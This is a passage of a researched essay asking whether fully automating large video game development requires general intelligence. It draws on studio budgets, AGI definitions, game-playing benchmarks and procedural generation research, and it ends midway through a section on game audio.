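# Does automating the making of a whole video game require general intelligence?

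## What making a game involves and what the question asks

A large video game combines level design, audio, writing, physics and graphics with a system of rules, and these parts have to keep working together when players do things nobody planned for. Programmers have used algorithms to generate parts of games since the early 1980s, and language models can now write small playable games from a typed request. We don't yet know whether a machine could make a whole large game without any human work, or whether such a machine would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly human-level competence across most kinds of intellectual work.

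One view is that a job this broad needs a maker with equally broad abilities. The other is that developers could make a finished game by combining specialised generators, each producing one kind of content, such as music or 3D models. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "game", "general" and "require" in different senses.

### How a studio makes a large game

The Engadget article *The wildest video game budgets can't hold a candle to GTA 6* lists actors, writers, programmers, animators, designers and composers among the people a big game needs, along with a separate team for testing near the end. The programmers usually build on a game engine, the software that draws the picture, simulates physics, reads the controller and runs the game's scripts. Unity, Unreal and Godot are well-known engines, and some large studios maintain their own. The games researcher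 Antonios Liapis notes in *Artificial Intelligence for Designing Games* that algorithms have always handled tasks such as collision checking and rendering in digital games, so software can clearly do part of the job.

Studios name and divide the stages differently, but the order is broadly the same. A small group starts with a concept and builds a prototype, a rough playable version with placeholder art, to find out whether the basic activity is fun. If it is, the team makes a vertical slice, which is a short section of the game at finished quality. From the slice, a publisher can see what it would be paying for, and the studio can roughly estimate what each further hour of game will cost. The team then grows for full production, when artists, level designers, writers, animators and sound staff produce content in bulk. Towards the end, the team stops adding features (alpha), then stops adding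 content (beta), and spends the remaining months fixing bugs, improving performance and passing the technical checks that console makers require before release. Many studios keep patching and extending a game for years afterwards.

Playtesting happens throughout development. People play the unfinished game while the developers look for what is broken, unclear or dull. Scripts can find some of the bugs, but nobody can tell from the code whether the game is worth playing. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2014) point out in *Computational Game Creativity* that to judge whether a set of rules is challenging or learnable, someone has to play the game, or a program has to simulate playing it. Players also find uses for rules that no designer intended. Liapis recounts that players of the fantasy game *Skyrim* discovered they could put a bucket over a character's head to block his line of sight,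 then steal everything around him.

*Grand Theft Auto VI*, an open-world game from Rockstar Games with a release date of 19 November 2026, gives an idea of how much work the largest games take. According to Bloomberg figures relayed in ComicBook.com's *Rockstar Debunks a Big GTA 6 Rumor*, Rockstar had 2,441 employees when it shipped its previous big game in 2018 and 4,711 in August 2026, and development took at least eight years. If the staff grew evenly, it averaged about 3,580 people, or about 28,600 person-years over eight years. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since the counts cover the whole company, including people who sold games or worked on other ones.

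The budget offers an unreliable cross-check. Rockstar has published no figure, but analysts estimate $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to Engadget. Accounts of Rockstar's response differ. ComicBook.com reports only that an executive denied the game had cost more than the Burj Khalifa, a Dubai tower that cost about $1.5 billion, while Hindustan Times, in *GTA 6 cost $1 billion to make*, quotes the company as putting it at "not over a billion dollars". If a year of one person's work costs $100,000 with overheads (an assumption, and staff in India and Scotland will cost different amounts), the analysts' range would buy 10,000 to 15,000 person-years. UK company filings suggest a higher figure. PC-Tablet, in *Analysts Estimate Grand Theft Auto VI Budget Crosses One Billion Dollars*, reports that Rockstar's Edinburgh studio alone spent over £2.14 billion on all its work between 2019 and 2025.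 These numbers support only a broad range of about 10,000 to 29,000 person-years.

People did nearly all of that work. The chief executive of Rockstar's parent company said generative AI had "zero part" in the creative process, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Analysts just revealed how much GTA 6 has cost to develop*. Much of the effort went into producing a large amount of content. PC-Tablet reports around 600,000 character animations, and Rockstar opened a studio in Los Angeles just to make the characters that players do not control.

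Most games in the industry's top class, known as AAA, are much smaller. Court documents put Sony's spending at $212 million for *Horizon Forbidden West* and $220 million for *The Last of Us Part II*. Activision told a Californian court that *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* took three years, a creative team of "hundreds of people" and over $450 million, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Court docs reveal Call of Duty games cost ‘up to $700 million’*. A team of 500 working for three years would put in 1,500 person-years. The $450 million figure covers the game's whole life, including work after launch. So does the $700 million that Game File, which first reported the filing, gives for a later game in the series.

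### Six kinds of creative work

Job titles vary from studio to studio, so researchers who want to automate games usually divide the work by kind of creativity. Liapis and colleagues set out such a division in 2014, and Liapis develops it in his later chapter as six facets:

- Visuals are everything on the screen. They carry information as well as style: a cracked floor tile in *Prince of Persia* hints that the floor may give way.
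- Audio covers music, voices and sound effects, such as the "huh?" of a guard who has heard the player in the stealth game *Thief*.
- Narrative is plot, dialogue and background story. The writer often cannot know in which order players will come across it.
- Levels are the spaces in which play happens. Designing them resembles architecture, in that a place has to look right and also work.
- Rules set the goals, the ways to win and lose, and the actions open to the player.
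- Gameplay is what happens when a player meets the other five at once. A designer can aim for a certain experience but cannot manufacture it directly.

Level design, audio, writing and graphics each fall into one facet of this scheme, but physics has no facet of its own. The engine supplies most of the physics, and designers tune it by deciding how high a character jumps, how a car grips the road, or whether a wall can break. An automated game-maker could therefore use the engine's simulation but would still have to choose these settings, which is part of designing the rules.

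The facets also constrain one another. A rule that sets the delay between the player's death and the restart also limits how long the death animation and its sound can last. Liapis gives a fuller example from *Amnesia: The Dark Descent*, a horror game whose protagonist loses his sanity in the dark and carries a lantern that runs out of oil. The level designers put most of the spare oil in dark rooms. Low sanity distorts the picture, which makes dark rooms even harder to see in, and the player hears an erratic heartbeat. Liapis finds it hard to tell which of these decisions came first and thinks it far more likely that they evolved together through playtesting. Researchers use the term "orchestration" for making the facets fit together. Both a set of specialised generators and a single general system would need some way to do this, though neither would have to copy how human teams do it.

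### What counts as general intelligence

Published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in whom they compare a machine with and in how many things it has to be good at. The "Levels of AGI" scheme from Google DeepMind grades systems on how well they perform compared with people and on how wide a range of tasks they can do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) think the scheme's "Competent AGI" level is the best match for many earlier definitions, though not all. A system reaches this level if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, regardless of how it does them. Skilled adults are people who have the skill being tested, so a system that composes music is compared with people who can compose.

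A Competent AGI would thus be about as good as a middling composer, programmer and level designer, though it could fall short in some areas. It might be able to make a playable game, but meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that people would buy it. Success at making games wouldn't show that a system is a Competent AGI, either. Morris and colleagues call a system narrow if it handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", regardless of how well it performs. They class AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than the best scientists, as superhuman and narrow. A machine that made superb games and could do nothing else might get the same label, although "narrow" would be an odd description of a system that writes, draws, composes and programs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a finer scale with five grades of generality.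 *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this scale as a response to the earlier scheme's choice between narrow and general. A complete game-maker would presumably fall somewhere in the middle of such a scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth a tenth of the score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Even a perfect score would not mean that a system could make a large game, since the test deliberately leaves out specialist know-how, and most well-educated adults cannot write a graphics renderer or compose the music for a boss fight. They could learn to, which is why the zero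 for memory matters. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers make up for the missing memory by feeding a model ever longer inputs, and that this fails on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context. A large game takes years to make, and only trials can settle whether written notes and project files can fill the gap.

This definition is also ambiguous because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, it does not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough. For games the difference is large. A system that composes good music on request may still not notice, without being asked, that the third level is silent.

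The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters about AI, uses the strictest of the definitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The composers, writers, artists, programmers and producers of a game studio all work in such occupations. AGI in this sense could therefore do nearly everything a studio does, unless the remaining 10% of tasks included something essential. But a machine could make excellent games without being AGI in this sense, because it might be unable to do the work of other occupations, such as tax law.

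None of this settles whether a set of specialist systems joined together could itself be general. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test each system as a whole, with any tools and modules built into it. By that rule, a music generator, a level generator and a language model directing them could count as one system. If it matched people on all ten faculties, being assembled from specialists would not disqualify it from being general. Burnell and colleagues concede that, awkwardly, a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. They also leave creativity off their list of faculties because the quality of a new work is so subjective. A system could therefore do well on all ten without showing that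 anyone would enjoy its games.

### What "required" could mean, and for which games

The claim that a whole game requires general intelligence has at least three readings:

- No system without general intelligence could ever do it (the impossibility claim).
- No system built by present methods could do it (the claim about present methods).
- The first system that does it will in fact be general (the prediction).

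The impossibility claim is the strongest, and a single narrow system that made a whole game would refute it. The failures of today's systems give it little support, because a better narrow system may succeed. Those failures do support the claim about present methods, but that claim goes out of date as methods change, and someone could accept it and still think that a very different narrow design would work.

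The prediction can be true even if the impossibility claim is false. AI companies are building broad models for other reasons, and one of these models might make a whole game before anyone bothers to perfect a narrow game-maker. In chess, a narrow system succeeded first. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Morris and colleagues list it as a narrow system in their table.

"Whole" also needs defining. On a natural reading, a person may supply the request, but the system has to make the content, put it together, find the faults and decide when the game is finished. A system that uses human playtesters can still qualify, since human studios use them too. But if a person reads the playtesters' complaints and tells the system what to change, that person is doing part of the design.

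The answer can also depend on the game. The industry loosely sorts games by budget and team size into indie (often made by one person or a handful), AA in the middle and AAA at the top. For automation, it helps to distinguish between small games, original games and large commercial games.

A small game is one that a single developer could finish in days or weeks, often by following a familiar pattern. AI systems already produce playable examples. *The video game industry's new cheat code*, an Axios article, describes demos that people made by prompting language models, many of them resembling well-known shooters. It adds that current models can only remake existing games, and that anything that looks new takes a lot of prompting. This is a reporter's assessment, not a test result, but it shows why originality needs separate treatment.

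An original game gives players rules or an experience that is new to them and that they want more of. It can be as small as *Tetris*. Board games need no animation, sound or plot, and a narrow program has already designed an original one. Liapis and colleagues cite Ludi, which designed the rules and board of *Yavalath*, a game that was sold commercially. The impossibility claim is therefore false for at least one kind of small original game, but it has not yet been shown false for a video game with all six facets.

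A large commercial game needs much more content than a small one, and its thousands of pieces must stay consistent over a production that takes people years. It may not need much more originality, since big studios often make sequels. A machine might therefore manage a huge, derivative sequel before it invents a small game that people want to replay.

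## The arguments for general competence and for joined specialists

The case for general competence starts from four premises about the work:

1. The facets of a game constrain one another, so nobody can finish one of them without knowing about the rest.
2. Someone has to judge whether the whole game is fun, and getting every part right doesn't guarantee that it is.
3. Judging a new game means learning to play it.
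4. A large game takes years to make, so the maker has to remember old decisions and revise them as the game changes.

All four are at least roughly true. They don't yet show that the maker must be generally intelligent, because a group of narrow systems might be able to divide the work. Most of the disagreement is about whether they could and what would coordinate them.

### How one change spreads through a game

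When an algorithm invents a new action for the player, it also limits which sound effects can go with it, since the sound has to suit the action's duration and purpose. Liapis and colleagues make this point about Mario's jump. Changing a jump's height also changes how long it lasts and how far it carries the character. Suppose a character jumps 3 metres high, runs at 6 metres per second and falls under a gravity of 30 metres per second squared, about three times the Earth's. A jump of height h under gravity g lasts 2√(2h/g) seconds, so this one lasts about 0.89 seconds and covers about 5.4 metres. If a designer raises the jump to 4 metres, it lasts 1.03 seconds and covers 6.2 metres.

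The old animation and sound are now too short. The level designer may also have put a 6-metre gap in front of a ruined tower to keep players out until they have met the character who explains it. Players can now clear the gap and reach the tower before they meet that character.

A short program could recalculate the jump and list every gap that has become passable, but it couldn't detect that the plot depended on this gap being impassable unless somebody had recorded that. The more of these links a team can write down beforehand, the less the premise supports generality. Liapis and colleagues suggest tying the facets together through an intended emotion or message. If the aim is fear, a system can use that aim to choose the music and visuals and to make enemies favor sneaking up from behind. They also mention a program that made platform games with pictures and sounds taken from a news story,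 though the levels and the player's actions were unrelated to the story.

About a decade ago, Togelius and Yannakakis argued in *General General Game AI* that a general level generator should coordinate with whatever is designing the other parts of the game. At the time, they knew of no system that tried to generate more than two parts of a game.

### Judging whether a game is fun

A program that generates games by trial and selection needs some measure of which ones to keep. In *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues evolved simple arcade games and needed a function that estimates a game's quality accurately to guide the search. The easy measures cover only part of quality. For instance, a program can confirm that a player can win without finding out whether winning is hard or interesting. Liapis and colleagues describe a more ambitious measure from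 2008, by Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They had a simulated player practise each generated game and favoured games that were learnable but not trivial. That is a plausible sign of a good game, although dull tasks can be learnable too.

Togelius and Yannakakis think that general intelligence implies general emotional intelligence, and that an AI with a full role in game design would have to recognise how people react across many games. Most of the work they reviewed modelled players of one game under controlled conditions. But one study found bodily signals that predicted players' experience in two quite different games, a predator-prey game and a racing game. This suggests that some reactions carry over between games, but two games are a small sample.

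A game-making system could also recruit human playtesters, but it would have to interpret what they say. A tester who calls a boss fight unfair may have missed the dodging lesson two rooms earlier, in which case the fight is fine and the lesson needs moving. To work that out, the system has to understand how people misread games, but it doesn't obviously need to understand much else.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder standard. He asks whether an AI system could have invented Go, which such systems can already play at world-champion level. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports his view that AGI will coincide with "true creativity", which for him includes forming the right scientific questions as well as answering them.

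The Go test measures originality and depth, so a system could pass it with a board game and still be unable to make a large video game. The result would also take a long time, because Go owes its standing to many generations of people who kept finding more in it, and nobody can know on release whether a new game will reward that much study. Hassabis treats inventiveness as necessary for AGI, which leaves open whether a narrow program could have it too. Ludi, the program that designed the board game *Yavalath*, had a little of it. Togelius and Yannakakis named abstract board games as the only genre in which generators had so far produced high-quality games.

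### Learning an unfamiliar game

If judging a game means learning it, then evidence on how well AI systems learn new games bears directly on whether they can make them. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues published a sceptical assessment in 2026. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that a language model facing a game it has not seen meets "almost certain failure". According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an account from the university's engineering school, they find a different weakness in each main method:

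- Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error over millions of plays, tends to produce an expert in one game. A change of colours on the screen can be enough to defeat it.
- Planning programs simulate possible moves before choosing one. They need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games can't provide.
- Language models learn from text and have seen few sequences of game states and actions.

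Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which a system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a person would need. According to Popular Science, one kind of reinforcement learning may need four million keyboard inputs to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while a person usually works out even new mechanics in under 10 hours.

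Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, ran something like a small version of this test. They had a language model write 100 simplified versions of popular games from the two shops, then gave people and seven leading models of the time two minutes with each game. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The models did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

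The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which near-zero scores pull down sharply. The models made no progress in 30 to 40 of the games, and Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. If a model scored 1% in 35 games, it would need a typical score of about 27% in the other 65 to average 8.5%. So the models failed completely at about a third of the games but could play the rest, though weakly.

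More recent results are much better. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine intelligence, released a set of unfamiliar games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without written instructions, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model has to discover how each one works and what its goal is. The foundation keeps most of the games secret because it wants every player to attempt them without having seen them before. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* adds that the foundation first confirmed that people could meet the same standard.

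The best model at launch scored about 0.5%. Six months later the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games). With a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the model scored 99.9%. "Almost certain failure" no longer describes the best models on games of this kind. The difference between the two scores also suggests that software around a model can supply some of the competence the model lacks.

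But ARC's games are abstract puzzles, so success at them doesn't show that a model could learn a long story game with a large world. There has been some progress with richer games. Popular Science cites SIMA 2, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that can play some 3D games it wasn't trained on. Google DeepMind (2026) says its systems have grown more general with each milestone, beginning with one that learned 49 Atari games without being engineered for any particular game. Luo and colleagues caution that reusing a learning method is different from carrying a learned skill into a new game. A later system, DreamerV3, used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks but learned each one separately.

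A game-maker may not need to learn games the way a customer does. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports that language models can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. Togelius told the interviewer that every model he tried on an updated benchmark failed. He and his colleagues explain the difference by comparing coding to a game that models have practised a great deal, with clear rules and immediate feedback from tests. A model can therefore write a game that runs without being able to judge whether it is good.

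A game-maker also has an advantage over a customer, because it has the code. It can give a testing program the exact rules and, for simple games, a fast simulation. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models develop a search procedure that works across games, then use each new game's rules to write advice on which moves look promising and how good a position is. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model invent and code games, then trained separate agents on each game by having them play against themselves. It may not matter if such an agent needs many more hours of play than a person, because a studio can run many copies at once.

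However, these methods aim to produce skilled players, while a designer often needs to know where a beginner gets stuck. Liapis and colleagues mention a program that won a 2009 *Super Mario* competition while playing in a distinctly inhuman way. A tester like that could approve a jump that most people would miss. A tester might also reject a puzzle that people can solve once they see the trick, since Queen Mary University of London describes research in which heavily trained self-play agents missed the best moves in simple games with an abstract arithmetic solution.

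For playtesting, a modest milestone may be more useful than winning the top 100 games. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked about a system that matches a human novice in a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes of play. A designer could find out a lot from a system that learned at that pace and made a novice's mistakes along the way. The playtesting premise is therefore strongest when it claims only that the maker needs either real people or a good model of how people learn.

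### The case for joined specialists

Nobody at a large studio could make its game alone. The composer doesn't write the physics code, and the programmer may be unable to draw. Groups of specialists already make every large game, so making one can't require a single worker to master every trade.

They don't need one long memory either. Rockstar's staff nearly doubled between 2018 and 2026, so at least 48% of the later workforce had not been there when the previous big game shipped. The newcomers relied on documents, project files and colleagues. An automated studio could keep design documents and a full history of changes, but these would only partly make up for a model's poor long-term memory, because a new employee also gets better at the job. Observer reports Hassabis's complaint that present models are "kind of frozen" once their developers release them, and that they need to keep learning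 from experience.

Game engines make it easier to divide the work. An engine accepts pictures, sounds and 3D models in standard file formats, whoever or whatever produced them, and whoever or whatever writes the script that plays a sound when a character jumps doesn't need to know anything about music. But a file format can guarantee only that a tune will load and play, so the tune may still be wrong for a funeral scene.

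There is also evidence that specialisation works better when the task stays the same. Togelius and Yannakakis looked at competitions between game-playing programs. In a car-racing contest, entries that relied heavily on machine learning did well at first, then lost to programs with many hand-written rules for that game. A program made almost entirely of hand-crafted strategies won several *StarCraft* contests. But in contests with many different games, general search and learning methods won easily.

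Making games may follow the same pattern. A company that wants a yearly sequel to one racing game could do well with generators tuned to that series, while a service that promises any game on request needs parts that can handle whatever customers ask for. Togelius and Yannakakis report that, in early results from a level-design contest, generating levels for any game proved much harder than generating them for one. They had also shown developers their own level-design tools. The developers often liked the tools but wanted them to work with the games they were making, which the tools couldn't do.

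Togelius's *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) links game-making to intelligence more directly. It argues that an AI able to play almost any video game and create a wide variety of them is intelligent by any reasonable standard. This may well be right, but it doesn't follow that making one large game takes the same ability.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a general version of the specialist view, which he calls "Comprehensive AI Services". He expects AI development to produce a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so the collection could expand to meet new demands. Under this model, no single agent needs to have all the abilities or pursue long-term goals of its own. For games, this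 would mean calling on separate music and animation services, as a studio hires contractors, and commissioning a new service when the game needs something unusual.

Drexler's subtitle describes these services "as General Intelligence", by which he means that a complete enough collection could do what a general intelligence could. His argument therefore supports the view that no single general agent is necessary more than the view that narrow abilities are enough. A collection for making games could be far smaller than the one he describes, since it could leave out services such as circuit design.

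The comparison with a human studio has a more important weakness. A studio's composers are specialists, but they also have ordinary common sense. If a producer tells the composer that a scene now takes place at night, the composer may ask whether the monsters are asleep and whether the player is hiding. A music generator responds to the prompt it receives, so in an automated studio something else has to think of such questions, as human employees do without being asked.

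### Whether the coordinator has to be general

Suppose the music generator returns a cheerful tune for a funeral scene. Some part of the system has to detect the mismatch, decide whether to change the tune or the scene, and send the right instruction to the right generator. It has to do the same for levels, dialogue, rules and pictures, in games that nobody has described to it before. Critics of the specialist view conclude that joining specialists only moves the general intelligence into the coordinator. Splitting the coordinator into specialists doesn't help, because those specialists would also need a coordinator.

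Defenders of joined specialists reply that coordination may require only specifications, checks and repair. The specification records what the parts must agree on. It might set the jump height and the mood of each scene, and state that no character may mention the king's death before the fourth chapter. The system checks each finished piece against the specification and sends any faulty piece back to its generator with a description of the fault. Liapis and colleagues sketched a similar arrangement in 2014, with one software agent for each kind of content and each agent's output limiting what the others could do. Luo and colleagues cite similar recent systems, including Play2Code, which connects a coding agent to a second program that plays the game in a browser and reports what happens.

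Some of this work needs very little intelligence. Togelius (2026), in *Agentic Procedural Content Generation*, notes that language models are poor at counting the keys in a level they have made and can't check whether a clear path joins two points. An ordinary program can do both in a fraction of a second. Togelius adds that the models can't playtest their levels either, and no simple program can do that.

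Noticing a fault is often easier than avoiding it, which also supports the reply. Most people can hear that a tune is wrong for a funeral, even though few could write a better one. A coordinator therefore doesn't need professional skill in every trade. This helps less with judging whether a game is fun, because faults there are hard to notice.

Someone also has to write the specification, and if the customer has asked only for "a game about lighthouses", writing it is most of the design work. The generators then have to follow it. A Scientific American article argues that most current models fall short when they have to follow the rules of an unfamiliar game, and proposes a "Gardner test" that would give a model unexpected rules and require it to play by them. A generator with this weakness could keep breaking an unfamiliar specification.

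Rules can also combine to produce effects that can't be seen in any one of them. *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models could tell how cards in a card game work together. The models often did badly, and mistakes about the order of events were among the most common. Newer models may do better, but the task is hard for people too. The designers of *Skyrim*, for example, didn't foresee that players would put buckets over shopkeepers' heads to steal without being seen.

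Developers who join several generators often use a language model to coordinate them. Such a model is much broader than a music generator but may still fall well short of AGI, as GPT-5 did on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If it can coordinate the making of a whole game, then the task doesn't require full general intelligence. But narrow parts alone wouldn't quite be enough either, because the system would depend on the broader language model.

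The two sides disagree mainly about how broad the coordinator has to be. I expect it to need a fair understanding of people, stories and how software fails, which is a lot but well short of competence in every occupation. Building such a system might not settle the matter, because under the rule that Burnell and colleagues propose, the coordinator and its generators count as one system. If together they could make any game on request, some people would call the whole system general and say this proved that general intelligence is required. A joined system that made excellent games of one kind and could do little else would be clearer evidence against that view.

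### What errors do to a game with six parts

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the checks. Suppose six generators each handle one facet, and each does acceptable work 90% of the time. Six facets make 15 pairs, such as music with levels or levels with story. Suppose also that each pair fits together 95% of the time. These rates are made up for illustration. If all the errors are independent, the chance of a sound game, meaning one with no errors at all, is

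0.90⁶ × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.53 × 0.46 ≈ 0.25.

Parts that are individually reliable thus give a sound game only one time in four. Now add a checker that finds and repairs 80% of errors. The failure rate drops from 10% to 2% for each facet and from 5% to 1% for each pair, and the chance becomes

0.98⁶ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.89 × 0.86 ≈ 0.76.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If several generators use the same language model, they may misread the request in the same way, and researchers have found correlations between the skills of coding agents. Such dependence changes how errors are spread across games, but not the average number per game, which is 6 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.05 = 1.35 before repair. If the errors are concentrated in the same games, up to 90% of games could have none, while if they are spread evenly, every game could have at least one.

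| Share of errors repaired | Average errors left per game | Sound games if errors are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 25% | 0% to 90% |
| 40% | 0.81 | 44% | 19% to 94% |
| 80% | 0.27 | 76% | 73% to 98% |

With good repair, then, if the independence assumption is wrong, the estimate falls from 76% to 73% at worst. The estimate depends far more on the 80% repair rate, which has its own independence assumption, that the checker doesn't share the generators' blind spots. A model that reviews dialogue it wrote may miss the mistakes it was prone to make, and if the repair rate fell from 80% to 40%, the share of sound games would fall to 44%.

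Repairs can cause new errors too. Each facet belongs to five pairs, so redoing the music to fix one mismatch could make it clash with any of the five other facets. If the new music has the original 5% chance of clashing with each one, the chance of at least one clash is about 23%. The checker has to retest the surrounding parts after every repair, and sometimes it should leave a small fault alone.

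The calculation also covers only pairs. In *Amnesia*, the scarce oil, dark rooms, failing sanity and distorted picture work as a group, and someone who checked them two at a time could miss the point of the design. Six facets make 20 groups of three. If each group had a 1% chance of failing in a way that no pair reveals, the 76% would fall to about 62%.

The size of the game matters even more. Suppose it has ten levels, each with its own six parts and 15 pairs. With 80% repair, the chance that all ten are sound is under 7%. To get back to 76%, the checker would have to repair about 98% of errors, even ignoring whether the levels are consistent with one another. Studios often release games with known bugs, so perfection is too strict a standard for a large game, but an automated studio would still need to tell a harmless bug from one that ruins the ending.

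Besides comparing files with a list, a useful checker therefore has to run the game, look and listen, reach rare situations, and trace each fault to the part that caused it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows how an easy check can mislead. A language model writes a program that imitates a game, and a planner uses the program to choose its moves. Such a program can predict the results of random moves accurately and still be inadequate for playing well, because random play may seldom reach the rule that decides a match. Similarly, a tester who wanders at random may never reach a game's last boss.

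The checker's false alarm rate also matters. If each of the 21 checks wrongly flags 5% of good work, about two-thirds of flawless games will get at least one false alarm. A system that acts on every alarm could keep changing a game that was already finished.

Luo and colleagues note that automated and human playtesters can find different faults, and Ying and colleagues used both when they made their 100 test games. Programs first simulated play and caught bugs, which the language model fixed. People then played each game and told the model what to change, over an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each. Players in the main experiment rated the finished games an average of 52 out of 100 for fun. Ying and colleagues didn't try leaving out the human feedback, so we don't know how much of that score it accounts for. The games were also adapted from already popular designs and meant to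 be played for a few minutes, so the people giving feedback had an easier job than someone judging a new game that takes 40 hours to finish.

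## What specialised generators can do for each part of a game

Anyone who combines several generators needs to know how often each one produces acceptable output, and who or what will detect its failures. Both depend on the kind of content. A program can prove that a puzzle has a solution but not that a joke is funny, and much of a game's content falls between these two in how fully a program can check it.

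### Level design

Procedural content generation is the production of game content by algorithm, and researchers apply it to levels in two main ways. A search-based generator makes a batch of rough levels, scores them, keeps the best, makes altered copies of those and repeats the process. The score might reward a long route to the exit and penalise unreachable treasure. A learned generator picks up patterns from existing levels. For example, a level of *Super Mario Bros.* can be written as a grid of characters, one per tile, and a language model can learn to continue the grid as it would continue a text. Some systems, such as MarioGAN, use both methods. In MarioGAN, a neural network learns what Mario levels look like, and an evolutionary algorithm then searches the network's possible outputs for levels with the properties a designer wants.

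MarioGPT, a language model from 2023, learned from just 37 levels. Luo and colleagues report that a game-playing program could finish 88.4% of the 250 new levels MarioGPT generated, with up to five attempts at each.

Copying patterns works less well when one mistake can ruin a level. In the warehouse puzzle *Sokoban*, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single box in the wrong corner makes the level unwinnable. Researchers who trained an earlier language model on *Sokoban* levels found it easier to control how much empty floor a level had than how long its solution was, because finding the solution's length requires solving the puzzle.

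A program can determine whether a small puzzle has a solution. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) counts a box-pushing level as playable if a breadth-first search solves it. The search tries every position the player can reach in one move, then every position in two moves, and so on until it finds a solution or runs out of new positions. It will find a solution if one exists, but the number of positions grows very quickly with the number of squares and boxes. A level with 30 floor squares and four boxes has at most about 710,000 positions, because there are 27,405 ways to place the boxes and 26 squares left for the player. With 60 squares and eight boxes, the maximum is about 133 billion.

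Larger games need a playing agent, which attempts the level without trying every possibility and often plays by simplified rules. This kind of check can be very inaccurate. In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026), a generator makes levels for *Lode Runner*, a game about collecting gold and digging holes to trap guards, and earns a reward when the checking program can reach more of the gold. The check leaves out digging and moving enemies so that it runs quickly, and only 22.67% of the original human-made levels pass it. It can also approve a level that nobody could win, because it ignores the order in which the player has to collect the gold. A generator trained on this reward gets no benefit from making levels that require digging, the game's most distinctive move.

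A language model that reads the rules could in principle test levels for any game. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six arcade-style games, with five levels per game and five runs per level. No model won a run of *Boulderdash*, in which falling rocks can trap the player, while the best search program won 56%. On *Sokoban* levels designed by people, a DeepSeek model won 24% of its runs and the search programs won none. The models saw only the current position, with no record of their earlier moves, and newer models may do better. But with results this uneven, an agent's failure to finish a level is weak evidence that the level is broken.

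Developers can also avoid many faults by limiting what the generator has to work with. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 system in which a language model built a library of rooms, facilities and mechanics for a survival-horror game, and the researchers reviewed it. An algorithm then assembled levels from the library and repaired them. Of 6,000 attempts, 95.47% passed a check in the Unity engine. This high rate is due to the reviewed library and the repair step as much as to the language model.

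A person still has to decide what a level is for and whether it differs enough from the previous one. *No Man's Sky* sold very well on the promise of a vast generated galaxy, but Liapis notes that critics complained its new planets weren't meaningfully different from those they had already visited. Designers can turn some of their intentions into checks. One 2026 tool for 3D obstacle courses lets a designer ask for a solution that avoids a certain area or uses only two jumps, then searches for a sequence of moves that does so. Human playtesters then solved the obstacles in the ways the designers had intended.

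### Audio

Commercial services such as Suno and Udio can generate a finished song, using large neural networks trained on a great deal of music. A song plays in a fixed order, but game music has to change in response to the player's actions, at times the composer can't predict.

If a game's music runs at 120 beats a minute with four beats to the bar, each bar lasts two seconds. A system that waits for the next bar before switching to battle music may be up to two seconds late, and the player's character may have died by then. Switching immediately may cut the tune off mid-phrase. Eight kinds of situation, such as exploring, hiding and fighting, also create 56 possible changes from one to another, all of which should sound intended.

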